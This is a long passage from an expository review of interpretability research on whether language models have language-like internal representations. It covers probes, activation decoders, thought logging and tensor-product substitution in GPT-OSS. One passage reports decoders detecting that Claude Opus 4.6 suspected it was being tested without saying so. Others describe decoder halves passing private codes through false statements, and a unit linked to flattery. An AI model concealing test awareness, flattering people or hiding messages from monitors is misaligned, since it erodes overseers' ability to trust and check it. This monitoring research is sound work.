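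| Test texts | Probe: all six right | Probe: overlap | Asking the model: all six right | Asking the model: overlap | Probe with random binding directions: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

With random binding directions, the probe almost never got a whole text right. Its overlap of 0.33 is what we would expect if it found all six attributes (countries, occupations and foods) but gave three of them to the wrong person, because the two lists would then share three statements out of nine. So the word probes alone account for about a third of the score on the templates, and the binding directions account for the rest. Many of the failures in Spanish probably come from the word probes. The food probe found the right foods in only 58 per cent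 of the Spanish texts, and the later steps could not correct its errors.

The probe also stayed fairly accurate when the model answered wrongly, so it was doing more than predicting the model's answers. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts, the model's answers were all correct for only 7 per cent of them, but the probe still got 98 per cent. They also trained a version of the model to answer wrongly in Spanish. Its answers then had no overlap with the truth, while the probe's overlap was 0.68. The network apparently kept a fairly accurate record of the text even when its answers contradicted it.

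The logical notation makes this record look more like a language than the evidence warrants. The procedure writes LivesIn because Laos is a country, without reading a predicate at any step, and would do the same if the text said that Alice was born in Laos. It can't write a negation, so for "Alice has never lived in Laos" it can only produce the false statement that she has, or nothing. The binding score is also symmetric, so even if it worked perfectly on "cats chase dogs", it would show that cats and dogs belong together but not which chases the other.

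Feng and colleagues found that the network groups a person with that person's properties, and that the grouping affects its answers. This structure is constituent-like, since the same name can go with any country. But Piccinini argued that a mind can attach properties to objects without having sentences, and the same is true of a network. Feng and colleagues leave roles and changes of state for later work. The results so far on changes of state suggest that a single vector may not hold the whole situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* probed Llama-3.1-70B after it had read about operations on the boxes, and found no consistent record of all the boxes at the final position.

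### Decoders that answer in sentences

A propositional probe can output only the words and relations that its designers listed. To remove that limit, researchers have trained language models to read activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give a language model a network's activations and a question, and the model answers in ordinary English. They train the model on question-and-answer pairs, yes-or-no tasks, and predicting the text around an activation.

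Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with the questions. They use two modified copies of the network. One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation vector and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor comes close, and it teaches the reconstructor to come closer. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

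1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The copies first learn from the language model Claude's summaries of the preceding text, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. After full training, the decoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

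Sometimes a decoder's text clearly reflects something the network uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The decoder's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the network's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The original description reflected a plan for a word that had not yet appeared, which a summary of the text so far would not need to include.

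But the same descriptions also include made-up details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims.

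That seriously limits anyone looking for sentence structure, because who did what to whom is a detail. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have much the same theme. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed single claims in descriptions from a publicly released decoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, but only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims made a clear difference. The true figure is probably higher, because a related check, run on a topic the activations were known to contain, detected it only 28 per cent of the time. Still, a decoder can evidently score well by getting the gist right and filling in the details.

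Dingeto also found private codes in small artificial worlds, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. The verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false statements as signals to each other. One such statement concerned a part of the text that the network had not yet processed. When he substituted a separately trained reconstructor, most of the dependence on false statements disappeared, but the dependence on true ones remained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their much larger decoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so private codes seem to be a risk of the method rather than a general explanation of its success.

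### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the criterion. If the reconstructor recovers the vector, the description contains enough information to identify it, but may contain nothing true about what the vector does. Similarly, the number 17 can identify "cats chase dogs" in a catalogue of sentences without conveying what the sentence means.

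*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an earlier result that supports them. A similar decoder by Chalnev wrote descriptions that picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so a handful of topic words could be enough to identify the activation.

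Šekrst and Geld's argument applies to the reconstruction score but less well to the rhyme experiment, where changing the description changed what the network did. They accept that such edits show a causal connection but leave open what kind of state they changed. That seems right, because the experiment is good evidence that the network's state had something to do with rabbits but doesn't indicate the format in which it represented them.

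Reconstruction can also make a digital code look graded, the opposite of the distortion we saw with classifiers. Suppose that a description fits two kinds of activation equally well, pure cats (1, 0) and pure dogs (0, 1). The reconstructor has to return a single vector, and the blend (0.5, 0.5) minimizes the average squared error, even though the network never produces it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead models the whole range of activations that a description allows. In decoders for three families of models, confabulation grew less with training on this richer signal than with training on single reconstructions.

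### Where the sentences come from

A decoder may also be reading the text indirectly. An activation carries much information about the words before it, so a capable decoder could recover those words and then answer as any reader would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. The same problem arises when a powerful probe parses the sentence for itself, but here the probe is an entire language model.

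To discourage it, Bauer and colleagues split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle only activations from the first part, and asked questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the words of the first. Training on such questions improved the oracle's overall score more than any other change they made. There is also some evidence that oracles get more than text out of activations. In one test, an oracle had to explain why the model Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given the activations for the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3-8B scored when answering the same question from the full text. Given only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26. On a set of narrower tasks, however, extra training never made the oracles outperform simple linear probes.

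Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead make the inversion explicit. Their decoder first reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate language model then answers questions about that text. This approach beat the best earlier method at recovering the gist by up to 17.1 percentage points. A reader can check the reconstructed text, but the second model does any grammatical analysis behind the answers.

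Even a decoder that avoided text inversion and never made a false claim would not settle the format of the representations it reads. Davies and Khakzar mention systems that caption images by training a language model on the output of a fixed image network, and they describe the language model as an extreme case of a powerful probe. Such a system might write "A cat is sitting on a mat", but this would not show that the image network contains a subject, a predicate and a preposition. The language model can only write sentences, so it would also use them to describe a map, a weather chart or a table of prices.

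A decoder can even add structure that the code lacks. In the plain sum of word vectors, for example, "mice chase cats" and "cats chase mice" have the same code, (1.5, 1.5). A language model that can recover the three words from this code will probably output "cats chase mice", because that is the more common event. The output has a subject and an object, and it is correct for half of the sentences. Testing the decoder on both sentences in pairs like this would show whether the activation distinguishes them. Success would rule out the plain sum, but a decoder could also succeed on a code with no reusable parts.

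The grammar of a decoder's answers is therefore not evidence for a language of thought. The answers contain negations, conjunctions and nested clauses, which is more than Piccinini's minimum requires, but they would contain these whatever the network's code was like. Evidence about the code has to come from how the activations change, for example whether replacing "cats" with "dogs" changes the vector in the same way whatever the rest of the sentence says.

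### Thought logging

Text decoders come close to a goal that Chalmers (2025) set for the field in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The goal is to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Much research on networks looks for concepts, but he argues that concepts are not enough. The concepts of killing and of humans are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, since a system that represents a war starting might believe that one has started or might aim to start one.

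Chalmers proposes a challenge he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take the facts about a network's computation and list the network's attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The log can't be complete, because anyone who believes it is raining arguably also believes it is raining or snowing, it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. So he suggests logging only the currently active attitudes, or the most important ones.

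Chalmers thinks this is possible in principle because philosophers have partial theories of what gives a mental state its content. On most of these theories, content depends on the information the state carries about the world, how the system uses the state, or both. Probes measure information and interventions test use, so he finds the evidence stronger when researchers alter what a probe has found and the network's behaviour changes to match.

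He finds that probes have several weaknesses as thought loggers. Researchers usually have to train a new probe for each proposition, so they can't discover propositions they hadn't thought of. They also need to know which propositions are true to label the training data, which is easy in a game but hard in the real world. And probes read something like belief, but it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. He finds the method of Feng and colleagues suggestive, though still highly regimented, and regards it as a partial answer to the first problem.

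Sparse autoencoders avoid the first problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labeled data, to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a very long list. The largest one Chalmers discusses, for Claude 3 Sonnet, has 34 million units, of which about 100 are active at any time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation, and one responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge. He considers the method promising because it is open-ended. But it mostly finds concepts, and it can't have a separate unit for every proposition. Another method would have to detect when "Australia" and "hot" combine into the proposition that Australia is hot, and he suggests that a binding probe might do this. The label given to a unit also doesn't always name a concept that the model has. A unit that is active when the model flatters people may reflect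 a habit of flattery, which doesn't require the concept of flattery.

The decoders of 2026 do better on these counts because they are open-ended and write whole propositions, often with an attitude towards them. The attitudes are the hardest part to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their decoder to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They read the decoder's descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any description did. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed suspicion, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any. Making the test questions more realistic tended to lower the share of transcripts showing suspicion, and pushing the network's activations towards suspicion raised it.

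Šekrst and Geld object that a state which only registered artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would have changed in the same way. The results support some difference inside the network between tests and ordinary use, but the word "suspects" comes from the decoder. The absence of suspicion in the decoder's output is also unreliable evidence that the model has none. On one evaluation, the decoder detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, and missed it even at words right next to those that expressed it.

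### Does thought logging need a language of thought?

Chalmers says that a system can have propositional attitudes without containing sentences. He extends the term to any state that represents the world as being a certain way. A mouse's inner map, for example, can be accurate or inaccurate, and even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. A log of these states describes them in sentences because its readers use sentences. He adds that some contents may not fit into English at all and may need a new notation.

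On one view he allows, a content is the set of possible situations in which it is true. "That spherical object is red" and "That red object is spherical" then have the same content, since they are true in the same situations. A thought log could accurately record them as one entry, but a sentence-like code would distinguish them. A log that records only content can therefore record all of it and still omit the evidence that bears on a language of thought.

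In practice, though, the project would be much easier if networks had something like a language of thought. Suppose a log has to record who lives where, for 50 names and 50 countries. Using a separate probe for each proposition would take 2,500 probes. If the network has reusable parts, the log needs only 100 directions and a way to tell which parts belong together, and it can report combinations that never occurred in training. The method of Feng and colleagues depends on such parts and would have failed if the network had stored each statement as an unanalysable whole, so its success is some evidence of structure in the network. A text decoder's success is not evidence of that structure, because a decoder can produce the same statements from a code with no parts.

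## Substitution and editing: replacing a network's activations with a symbolic formula

A probe may use only a small part of an activation vector, so its success leaves the rest unexplained. In a more demanding test, researchers start from the sentence, compute what the whole vector should be if it consists of words bound to roles, and put the computed vector into the network in place of the real one. If the network still gives the right answers, the computed vector contains the information needed to produce them. McCoy and colleagues describe the first method as finding structure in vectors and the second as finding the structure of vectors.

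Their method, DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"), fits a tensor product representation (TPR) to a network's activations. They applied it to small networks that rearrange letters and to seven language models, most thoroughly to GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights.

### A network that reverses lists

The method is easiest to follow in a network that turns Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder takes in the letters one at a time and compresses them into a single vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of this network, and all ten reversed every list in a test set of new lists. The vector must therefore hold both the letters and their order. To find out how, the researchers did the following:

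1. They chose the fillers and roles. The fillers were the letters, and the roles were a guess about how the network records position.
2. They fitted a TPR. Training adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors and the final matrix and shift until the formula's output for each list was as close as possible to the encoder's vector.
3. They gave the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists in place of the encoder's.
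4. They counted how often the decoder wrote the entire reversed list correctly.

The formula is fitted using only the distance between the vectors, not the decoder's output, so it is not trained on the test used to evaluate it. The researchers tested five hypotheses about the roles.

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles | Fit to the reversing network |
|---|---|---|---|
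| Left to right | second | 6 | Poor |
| Right to left | third from the end | 6 | Nearly as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | second from the start and third from the end | 21 | At least 99.98% correct in all ten copies |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 | Worse than bidirectional |
| Bag of words | present | 1 | Poor |

The left-to-right scheme failed because it constrains the formula, even though it describes every list completely. If the first letter's role is just "first", changing that letter from Q to V must change the vector by the same amount in a two-letter list as in a six-letter list. The reversing network apparently doesn't work that way, which makes sense because the first letter ends up second in one output and sixth in the other.

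Other designs and tasks gave similar results. McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network to copy lists, reverse them, or interleave letters from the two ends. One kind was a transformer whose decoder had access only to the vector at the first position, so that vector had to encode the whole list. With bidirectional roles, the formula's average accuracy was 97.3 per cent for this transformer when it was trained to reverse lists, and above 99 per cent for the other eleven combinations of design and task. The neighbour scheme always did worse, although its 729 roles gave the formula far more numbers to adjust. As a control, the researchers trained networks to put letters into alphabetical order, where the input order doesn't matter. Even the bag-of-words scheme fitted these networks reasonably well.

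### What a full stop holds

In the seven language models, each vector can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The full stop is therefore the first position whose vector could represent the whole sentence, and McCoy and colleagues analysed that vector at five layers of each model. They first trained a separate decoder, a six-layer transformer, to reproduce the preceding words from this one vector. It reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. It usually got more than 85 per cent of noun lists exactly right, and more than 50 per cent of complex sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer".

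They then fitted TPRs to the vectors and passed the computed vectors to the same decoder. With the roles subject, verb and object, the decoder again reproduced every simple sentence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the formula had enough dimensions that it could have learned a separate vector for every pair, such as spy-as-subject, without reusing anything across pairs. The sentences drew on only 96 nouns and verbs, while each filler vector had 100 numbers, as did each of the three role vectors.

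Linear roles give a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence, and syntactic roles give its place in the grammar, such as "adjective of the subject". The two coincide in the simple sentences, where the subject is always the second word, but they differ in the complex ones, so the researchers could compare them there. The linear roles consistently fitted better. The decoder might have caused this, since it had been trained to write words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to write syntax trees instead. The linear roles still fitted better. The researchers conclude that the vectors mainly hold word order and suggest that the new decoders had learned to do the parsing themselves, as a powerful probe might.

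This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a language of thought in these vectors. A record that the second word was "polite" and the third was "runner" is a copy of the text, and the same scheme would work equally well for a shopping list. The vector records a string of tokens, which are digits by Piccinini's definition, although the record itself is a blend of continuous numbers. The experiments on GPT-OSS suggest that vectors at other positions contain more grammar.

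### Replacing what GPT-OSS computes about a problem

The experiments on full stops don't show that the language models use this structure, because the system reading the vectors was a decoder that the researchers had trained. With GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues had the language model itself produce the answers. It worked on six tasks:

- Arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- Syllogisms, in which it had to return the first listed conclusion that followed from two premises.
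- Code execution, in which it had to predict the output of a short Python program that manipulates lists.
- Three grammatical tasks: turning a sentence into the passive, into the present tense, or into a question.

The formula supplied the vectors at all 25 layers for every part of the prompt that could vary between problems. Only the fixed instructions and worked examples kept their original vectors. GPT-OSS then had to generate its answer without any of its own processing of the problem.

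The researchers compared schemes in which each vector held only its own word with schemes in which it also held every earlier word. They also compared roles based on position in the string with roles designed for each task. The best scheme on all six tasks used task-specific roles and included the earlier words in each vector. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would hold all five words, and the role of "spy" there would be "subject noun, in the vector of an object noun". With this scheme, GPT-OSS did nearly as well with the formula's vectors as with its own. The largest gap in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

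This is better evidence than the full stops provide, because the model's answers depended on the formula. But the experiment measured only how many answers were right, and that number can stay the same even if the model gets different problems right. GPT-OSS solved 76 per cent of the syllogisms with its own vectors. If it also solved 76 per cent with the formula's vectors, it could still have switched between right and wrong on up to 48 per cent of the problems, because its errors in the two conditions need not overlap. This could have happened on a smaller share of problems in the other tasks, because GPT-OSS got at least 94 per cent right on each.

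### Editing one constituent

A network could accept whole substituted vectors without being sensitive to their parts. To test for this sensitivity, McCoy and colleagues used "constituent surgery", a technique that Paul Soulos and others had introduced in 2020. Because a TPR is a sum, a researcher can change Q M Z into Q M U by subtracting the formula's vector for Z in third place and adding its vector for U in third place.

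The letter-pair code from the discussion of tensor products shows how editing differs from substitution. In that code, CA was (7, 7) and BA was (6, 5), so changing the first letter from C to B subtracted (1, 2). Suppose that a network's real vector for CA is (7.2, 6.9) because it also carries something the formula leaves out. Substitution would replace it with (6, 5), while the edit gives (6.2, 4.9), which keeps the remainder of (0.2, −0.1). An edit therefore tests a single constituent without changing the rest of the vector.

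Edits worked almost perfectly in the small networks. At the full stops, they worked nearly as often as the decoder succeeded on unedited vectors. In GPT-OSS, the researchers tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and on average 90.3 per cent succeeded. Changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, for instance, should change the answer from −14 to −34. Most of the examples that the researchers describe in detail did better than the average:

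| Edit | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one number with another | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
| Replace an element of a list | Code | 0.99 |
| Change which function the program calls | Code | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Code | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | Present tense | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | Present tense | 0.892 |
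| Move a relative clause in the same way | Present tense | 0.958 |

The relative clauses are the most impressive case. Moving one from a singular noun to a plural one requires changing the verb inside it, from "helps" to "help", and GPT-OSS usually made that change.

McCoy and colleagues read the shortfall from 100 per cent as a sign that GPT-OSS doesn't treat its constituents exactly as a symbol system would. That may be right, but GPT-OSS also makes mistakes without any editing, especially on syllogisms, so ordinary errors could account for part of the shortfall.

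The companion study, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026), compares such edits with activation patching, a standard technique. The prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should end with "actor". In activation patching, the researcher runs a second prompt about a linguist and copies one of its vectors into the first run to see whether the ending changes to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead used a fitted TPR to compute the difference between the two subjects. The computed version had almost exactly the same effects as the copied one across all layers and positions in three language models, with correlations above 0.999. This suggests that, in this case, the formula captured nearly everything that mattered about the change of subject.

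### Why moving a word takes many edits

Under the best scheme for GPT-OSS, the vector at each word also encodes the words before it. To turn "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", McCoy and colleagues therefore edited the vectors at "spy", "helped", the second "the", "poet" and the full stop, at every layer. They then repeated the experiments, editing only the vectors at the target word. Changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often.

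They infer that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at that word's position but spreads information about structure over many positions. In "The spy helped the clever poet", a researcher might try to make the spy clever by changing only the vector at "clever". The vectors at "poet" and at the full stop would still encode the poet as clever. So in GPT-OSS, leftover copies of the old structure can make an edit of syntax fall short, whether or not the code is digital.

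Role edits could also succeed for an uninteresting reason. Linear roles fitted GPT-OSS nearly as well as syntactic ones on the grammatical tasks, so an edit that was supposed to move an adjective within the grammar might only have moved it along the string. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

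Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. In one sentence, though, the adjective leaves a phrase that modifies the subject, and in the other it leaves the direct object. If GPT-OSS only tracked places in the string, the edit computed for either sentence should work on both.

In the present-tense task, edits to these sentences always succeeded when they matched the sentence and never did otherwise. The result was less clear for sentences with relative clauses. When the edit moved an adjective towards the start of such a sentence, matching edits succeeded 98 and 100 per cent of the time, but mismatched edits still succeeded 39 and 61 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS thus represents more than word order, but its roles may not be purely grammatical. A mixture of grammar and position would fit Piccinini's view that processing responds to syntax and other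 features, though two grammatical roles with similar vectors could produce the same result.

Unlike the original transformer, GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to its activations, so the edits must have changed position information that the network had learned to put there.

### Pairs the formula has not seen

A network might still have a separate vector for each pair, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, with no parts shared between pairs. A sum of these vectors would pass the substitution test, and researchers could edit it by replacing one pair's vector with another's. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when they fitted the formula. In the letter experiments, for example, they left out every list with C in third place. The formula can then predict the vector for C-in-third-place from lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place, but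 only if the network builds that vector from reusable parts.

They compared the results with a generous baseline, which assumes that the formula handles familiar pairs perfectly and that the decoder can tell which letters are left over, but not where they go. If a list of six letters has three pairs that are new to the formula, the three leftover letters can fill the gaps in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so guessing gives the right list one time in six. With n new pairs, the baseline is 1/n!, which is 0.5 for two pairs and less than 0.01 for five.

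Most networks beat this baseline easily once there were several unseen pairs. The exceptions were the standard transformer trained to interleave letters, the first layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues also built networks with known codes, some made of reusable parts and some not, and the test distinguished the two kinds.

The result depended heavily on how they fitted the formula. In preliminary runs on the full stops of three language models, the standard method got every example with five unseen pairs wrong. Adding a penalty that pushed the formula to use fewer dimensions raised accuracy to between 86 and 90 per cent. The penalty discouraged the formula from storing each pair separately. The shared parts the formula then learned could predict new vectors only if the network's own vectors had shared parts, so the improvement doesn't mean that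 the penalty created the structure. The failure without the penalty confirms that even a perfect fit to familiar pairs is not evidence of reusable constituents.

Arithmetic shows the difference most clearly. In the preliminary runs with two unseen pairs, the formula scored 0.43 with the penalty, below the baseline of 0.5, yet edits that replaced one number with another succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS may store "3 as the second number" as a unit, in which case a researcher could edit it successfully without having found a reusable 3. McCoy and colleagues caution that noise could also push a result below the baseline. Either way, the successful edits don't settle whether the parts are reusable.

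Zhang and McCoy found another sign of reuse. They built probes for the subject and the object from a single fitted TPR. The probes used the same word vectors and differed only in the role they read. For the sentence model EmbeddingGemma, these probes were at least 99.8 per cent accurate. For ModernBERT, the subject probe was 90 per cent accurate, compared with 99 per cent for an ordinary trained probe. Ordinary probes can miss structure that substitution finds. In one of their list-reversing networks, a trained linear probe identified the first letter only 59 per cent of the time, even though the decoder reversed 99.96 per cent of the lists when given the formula's vectors.

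The tests on unseen pairs concern the network's code, and a network with a systematic code may still behave unsystematically. McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs from the formula, but the networks had been trained on those pairs. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise the combinations a network is trained on without preparing it for new ones. If so, a network could have constituents and still lack the guarantee of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted constituents to provide.

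### What the researchers supply

DISCOVER can't find a role that nobody has proposed. McCoy and colleagues chose the fillers and roles by hand because they wanted to study how networks represent structure in cases where they could make a good guess at the structure. An earlier version by Soulos and others learned the roles automatically. Roles chosen by hand can fail, as the left-to-right scheme did, and a larger set of roles doesn't always fit better. For lists of nouns, a scheme with 12 positions fitted the full stops better than one with 301 roles based on the preceding word.

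The more serious problem is that a scheme can fit well even if it makes distinctions that the network doesn't. Suppose that a network uses left-to-right roles. A bidirectional scheme has separate roles for "first of three" and "first of four", but fitting can give them the same vector, and the formula then matches the network perfectly even though the network doesn't distinguish the two roles. The best scheme for turning sentences into the passive has 1,130 roles, and its success doesn't show that GPT-OSS distinguishes all of them. The researchers also assumed the same roles at every layer, although they think that different layers probably hold different information.

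McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing roles until the fit gets worse. They didn't do so because they only wanted to show that some TPR fits, which is enough to conclude that networks bind fillers to roles. Showing that a network represents a grammatical subject requires removing roles in this way and also separating roles that coincide in the data. For example, the input sentences in the passive task are all active, so the role labelled "subject" could equally be "the one who acts".

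### Binding without predication

Even a network that reuses its roles and fillers may not meet Piccinini's minimum for a language. In the formula for "The spy helped the poet", "helped" is a filler in a role, just like "spy" and "poet", and nothing makes it a predicate that applies to them. The networks that rearrange letters have the same kind of code and pass the same tests, but a string like Q M Z can't be true or false. Piccinini's objection to treating role-filler independence as a mark of a language of thought therefore applies here too.

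GPT-OSS's behaviour provides information that the formula leaves out. To put a sentence into the passive correctly, the model has to treat the verb, subject and object differently, and editing their roles changes the output accordingly. This suggests that later processing is sensitive to part of the distinction between predicates and their arguments. But a program can produce a passive sentence by swapping two noun phrases and adjusting the verb, without representing that one person helped another.

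The experiments also don't show that whole sentences combine. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet, and the baker called the judge", McCoy and colleagues used six roles, including "subject of the first sentence" and "subject of the second sentence". The formula could give these two roles unrelated vectors. Smolensky's nested roles would relate them through a shared vector for "subject", but the experiments used only unstructured roles. A direct test would fit the formula to one clause, then check whether applying the same fixed change to all its role vectors made them work for the other clause.

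### When the idealised vectors work better

In one experiment, a decoder reproduced more sentences from the formula's vectors than from real ones, even though it was trained only on real vectors. For complex sentences at a middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reproduced 71 per cent from the full stop's real vector and 96 per cent from the vector that the formula computed with linear roles. McCoy and colleagues explain that the decoder learned to rely on the real vectors' symbolic structure, which is only approximate, and that the formula supplies a cleaner version of it. They present the result as direct support for limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them.

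The decoder clearly relies on something that the formula captures. It is harder to tell whether the underlying code is approximately symbolic, because the formula has an advantage over the network. It computes its vector from the correct sentence, and the contribution it assigns to each word is roughly an average over many sentences. Suppose that ten sentences have "cats" as their subject, and that the decoder outputs "cats" whenever the first of two numbers is larger. In eight sentences the network holds (1, 0), and in the other two it mistakenly holds (0, 1). The average is (0.8, 0.2). The decoder outputs "cats" for eight of the ten real vectors, but for all ten sentences if each vector is replaced with the average.

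In this example, the network's code was perfectly digital and sometimes wrong. A graded code with vectors scattered around (0.8, 0.2), two of them on the wrong side of the boundary, would have given the same scores. Either kind of code could therefore produce an improvement from 71 to 96 per cent, so this result supports limitivism less directly than McCoy and colleagues think.

The remainder that the formula removes may also be useful. A language model uses its vector at the full stop to predict the text that follows, while the decoder only had to reproduce the preceding text. Information about the topic of the next sentence would help the model but hinder the decoder. The result is compatible with Piccinini's claim that language-like representations share their medium with many other features, but it is not evidence that the remainder contains such features.

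Zhang and McCoy measured the size of the remainder. They used sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", which differ only in their subject, verb and object. For three models designed to produce sentence vectors, a TPR explained 90 to 94 per cent of the variance. For the full-stop vectors of three ordinary language models, including GPT-OSS, it explained only 64 to 74 per cent. They suggest the gap arises because training doesn't specifically optimise full-stop vectors to represent sentences.

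The unexplained quarter to a third can't be random noise, since a language model computes essentially the same vector each time it processes the same sentence. The TPR also had enough dimensions to give every word in every role its own contribution. Unless the fitting fell short, the remainder must depend on combinations of words, such as how likely a carpenter is to see a magician. This seems to fit the nondigital picture, in which a constituent's effect on the vector varies with its context. But a large remainder need not affect behaviour. In one small network that reversed lists, the formula explained 83 per cent of the variance, and the decoder still reversed every list correctly when given the formula's vectors.

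The substitutions in GPT-OSS bear directly on whether the network itself uses the remainder, which is what matters for the nondigital hypothesis. In the formula, each filler is either present or absent, so a given set of words and roles always produces the same vector. Substituting this vector for the real one removes any differences of degree that the real one might have carried. The largest loss was 2.36 points, which is close to the Classical prediction that nothing will change. The patching experiments also came close to this prediction, since the computed edits worked as well as real vectors.

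This counts less against the nondigital hypothesis than it might, because the tasks gave GPT-OSS little reason to use differences of degree. McCoy and colleagues point out that a simple symbolic program could solve all of them. In the present-tense task, they restricted the sentences so that no grammatical ambiguity could affect the right answer. They propose extending DISCOVER to roles that hold a weighted blend of fillers. An ambiguous sentence such as "The dog chased the man with the stick" would be a good first test. If GPT-OSS keeps both readings partly active, substituting a formula that binds the stick to only the dog or only the man will remove the other reading, and the model's later answers about who had the stick should become more one-sided.

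## Tracing studies: how language models bind words to roles and hold quantities

McCoy and colleagues' substitutions show that GPT-OSS can answer from vectors built out of fillers and roles, but not how it computes the answer from them. Tracing studies investigate that computation. Most use activation patching, which copies part of a network's activations from a run on one text into a run on another. Repeating this at different layers and positions shows where the network stores a piece of information and which later steps depend on it.

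Some of these studies have found mechanisms that resemble the pointers and variables of a computer program, while others have found quantities represented along smooth curves. Nonclassical LOT requires the same representations to have both language-like structure and a nondigital code, so a key question is whether the two kinds of findings apply to the same representations.

### Tags that bind a name to a country

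Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, told the language model LLaMA-30b that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with matching tags, and that each tag is a vector added to the vector for the word:

activation at a word = vector for the word + tag for its pair

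A toy version has three numbers per vector. The first two identify the country, and the third is the tag, which is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

1. As the network reads the text, France gets the vector (3, 0, 1) and Thailand gets (0, 3, −1). Alice's vector also carries the tag 1, and Bob's carries −1.
2. To answer a question about Bob, the network looks for the country with the tag −1. It finds Thailand and outputs "Bangkok".
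3. In a real vector, the researchers can't see which part is the tag. They therefore average the vectors of second countries over many texts and subtract the average for first countries. The countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the tags, (0, 0, −2).
4. They add this difference to France, which becomes (3, 0, −1), and subtract it from Thailand, which becomes (0, 3, 1). Bob's tag now matches France, so the network should answer "Paris".
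5. If they also swap the tags of the two names, Bob matches Thailand again and the answer should return to "Bangkok".

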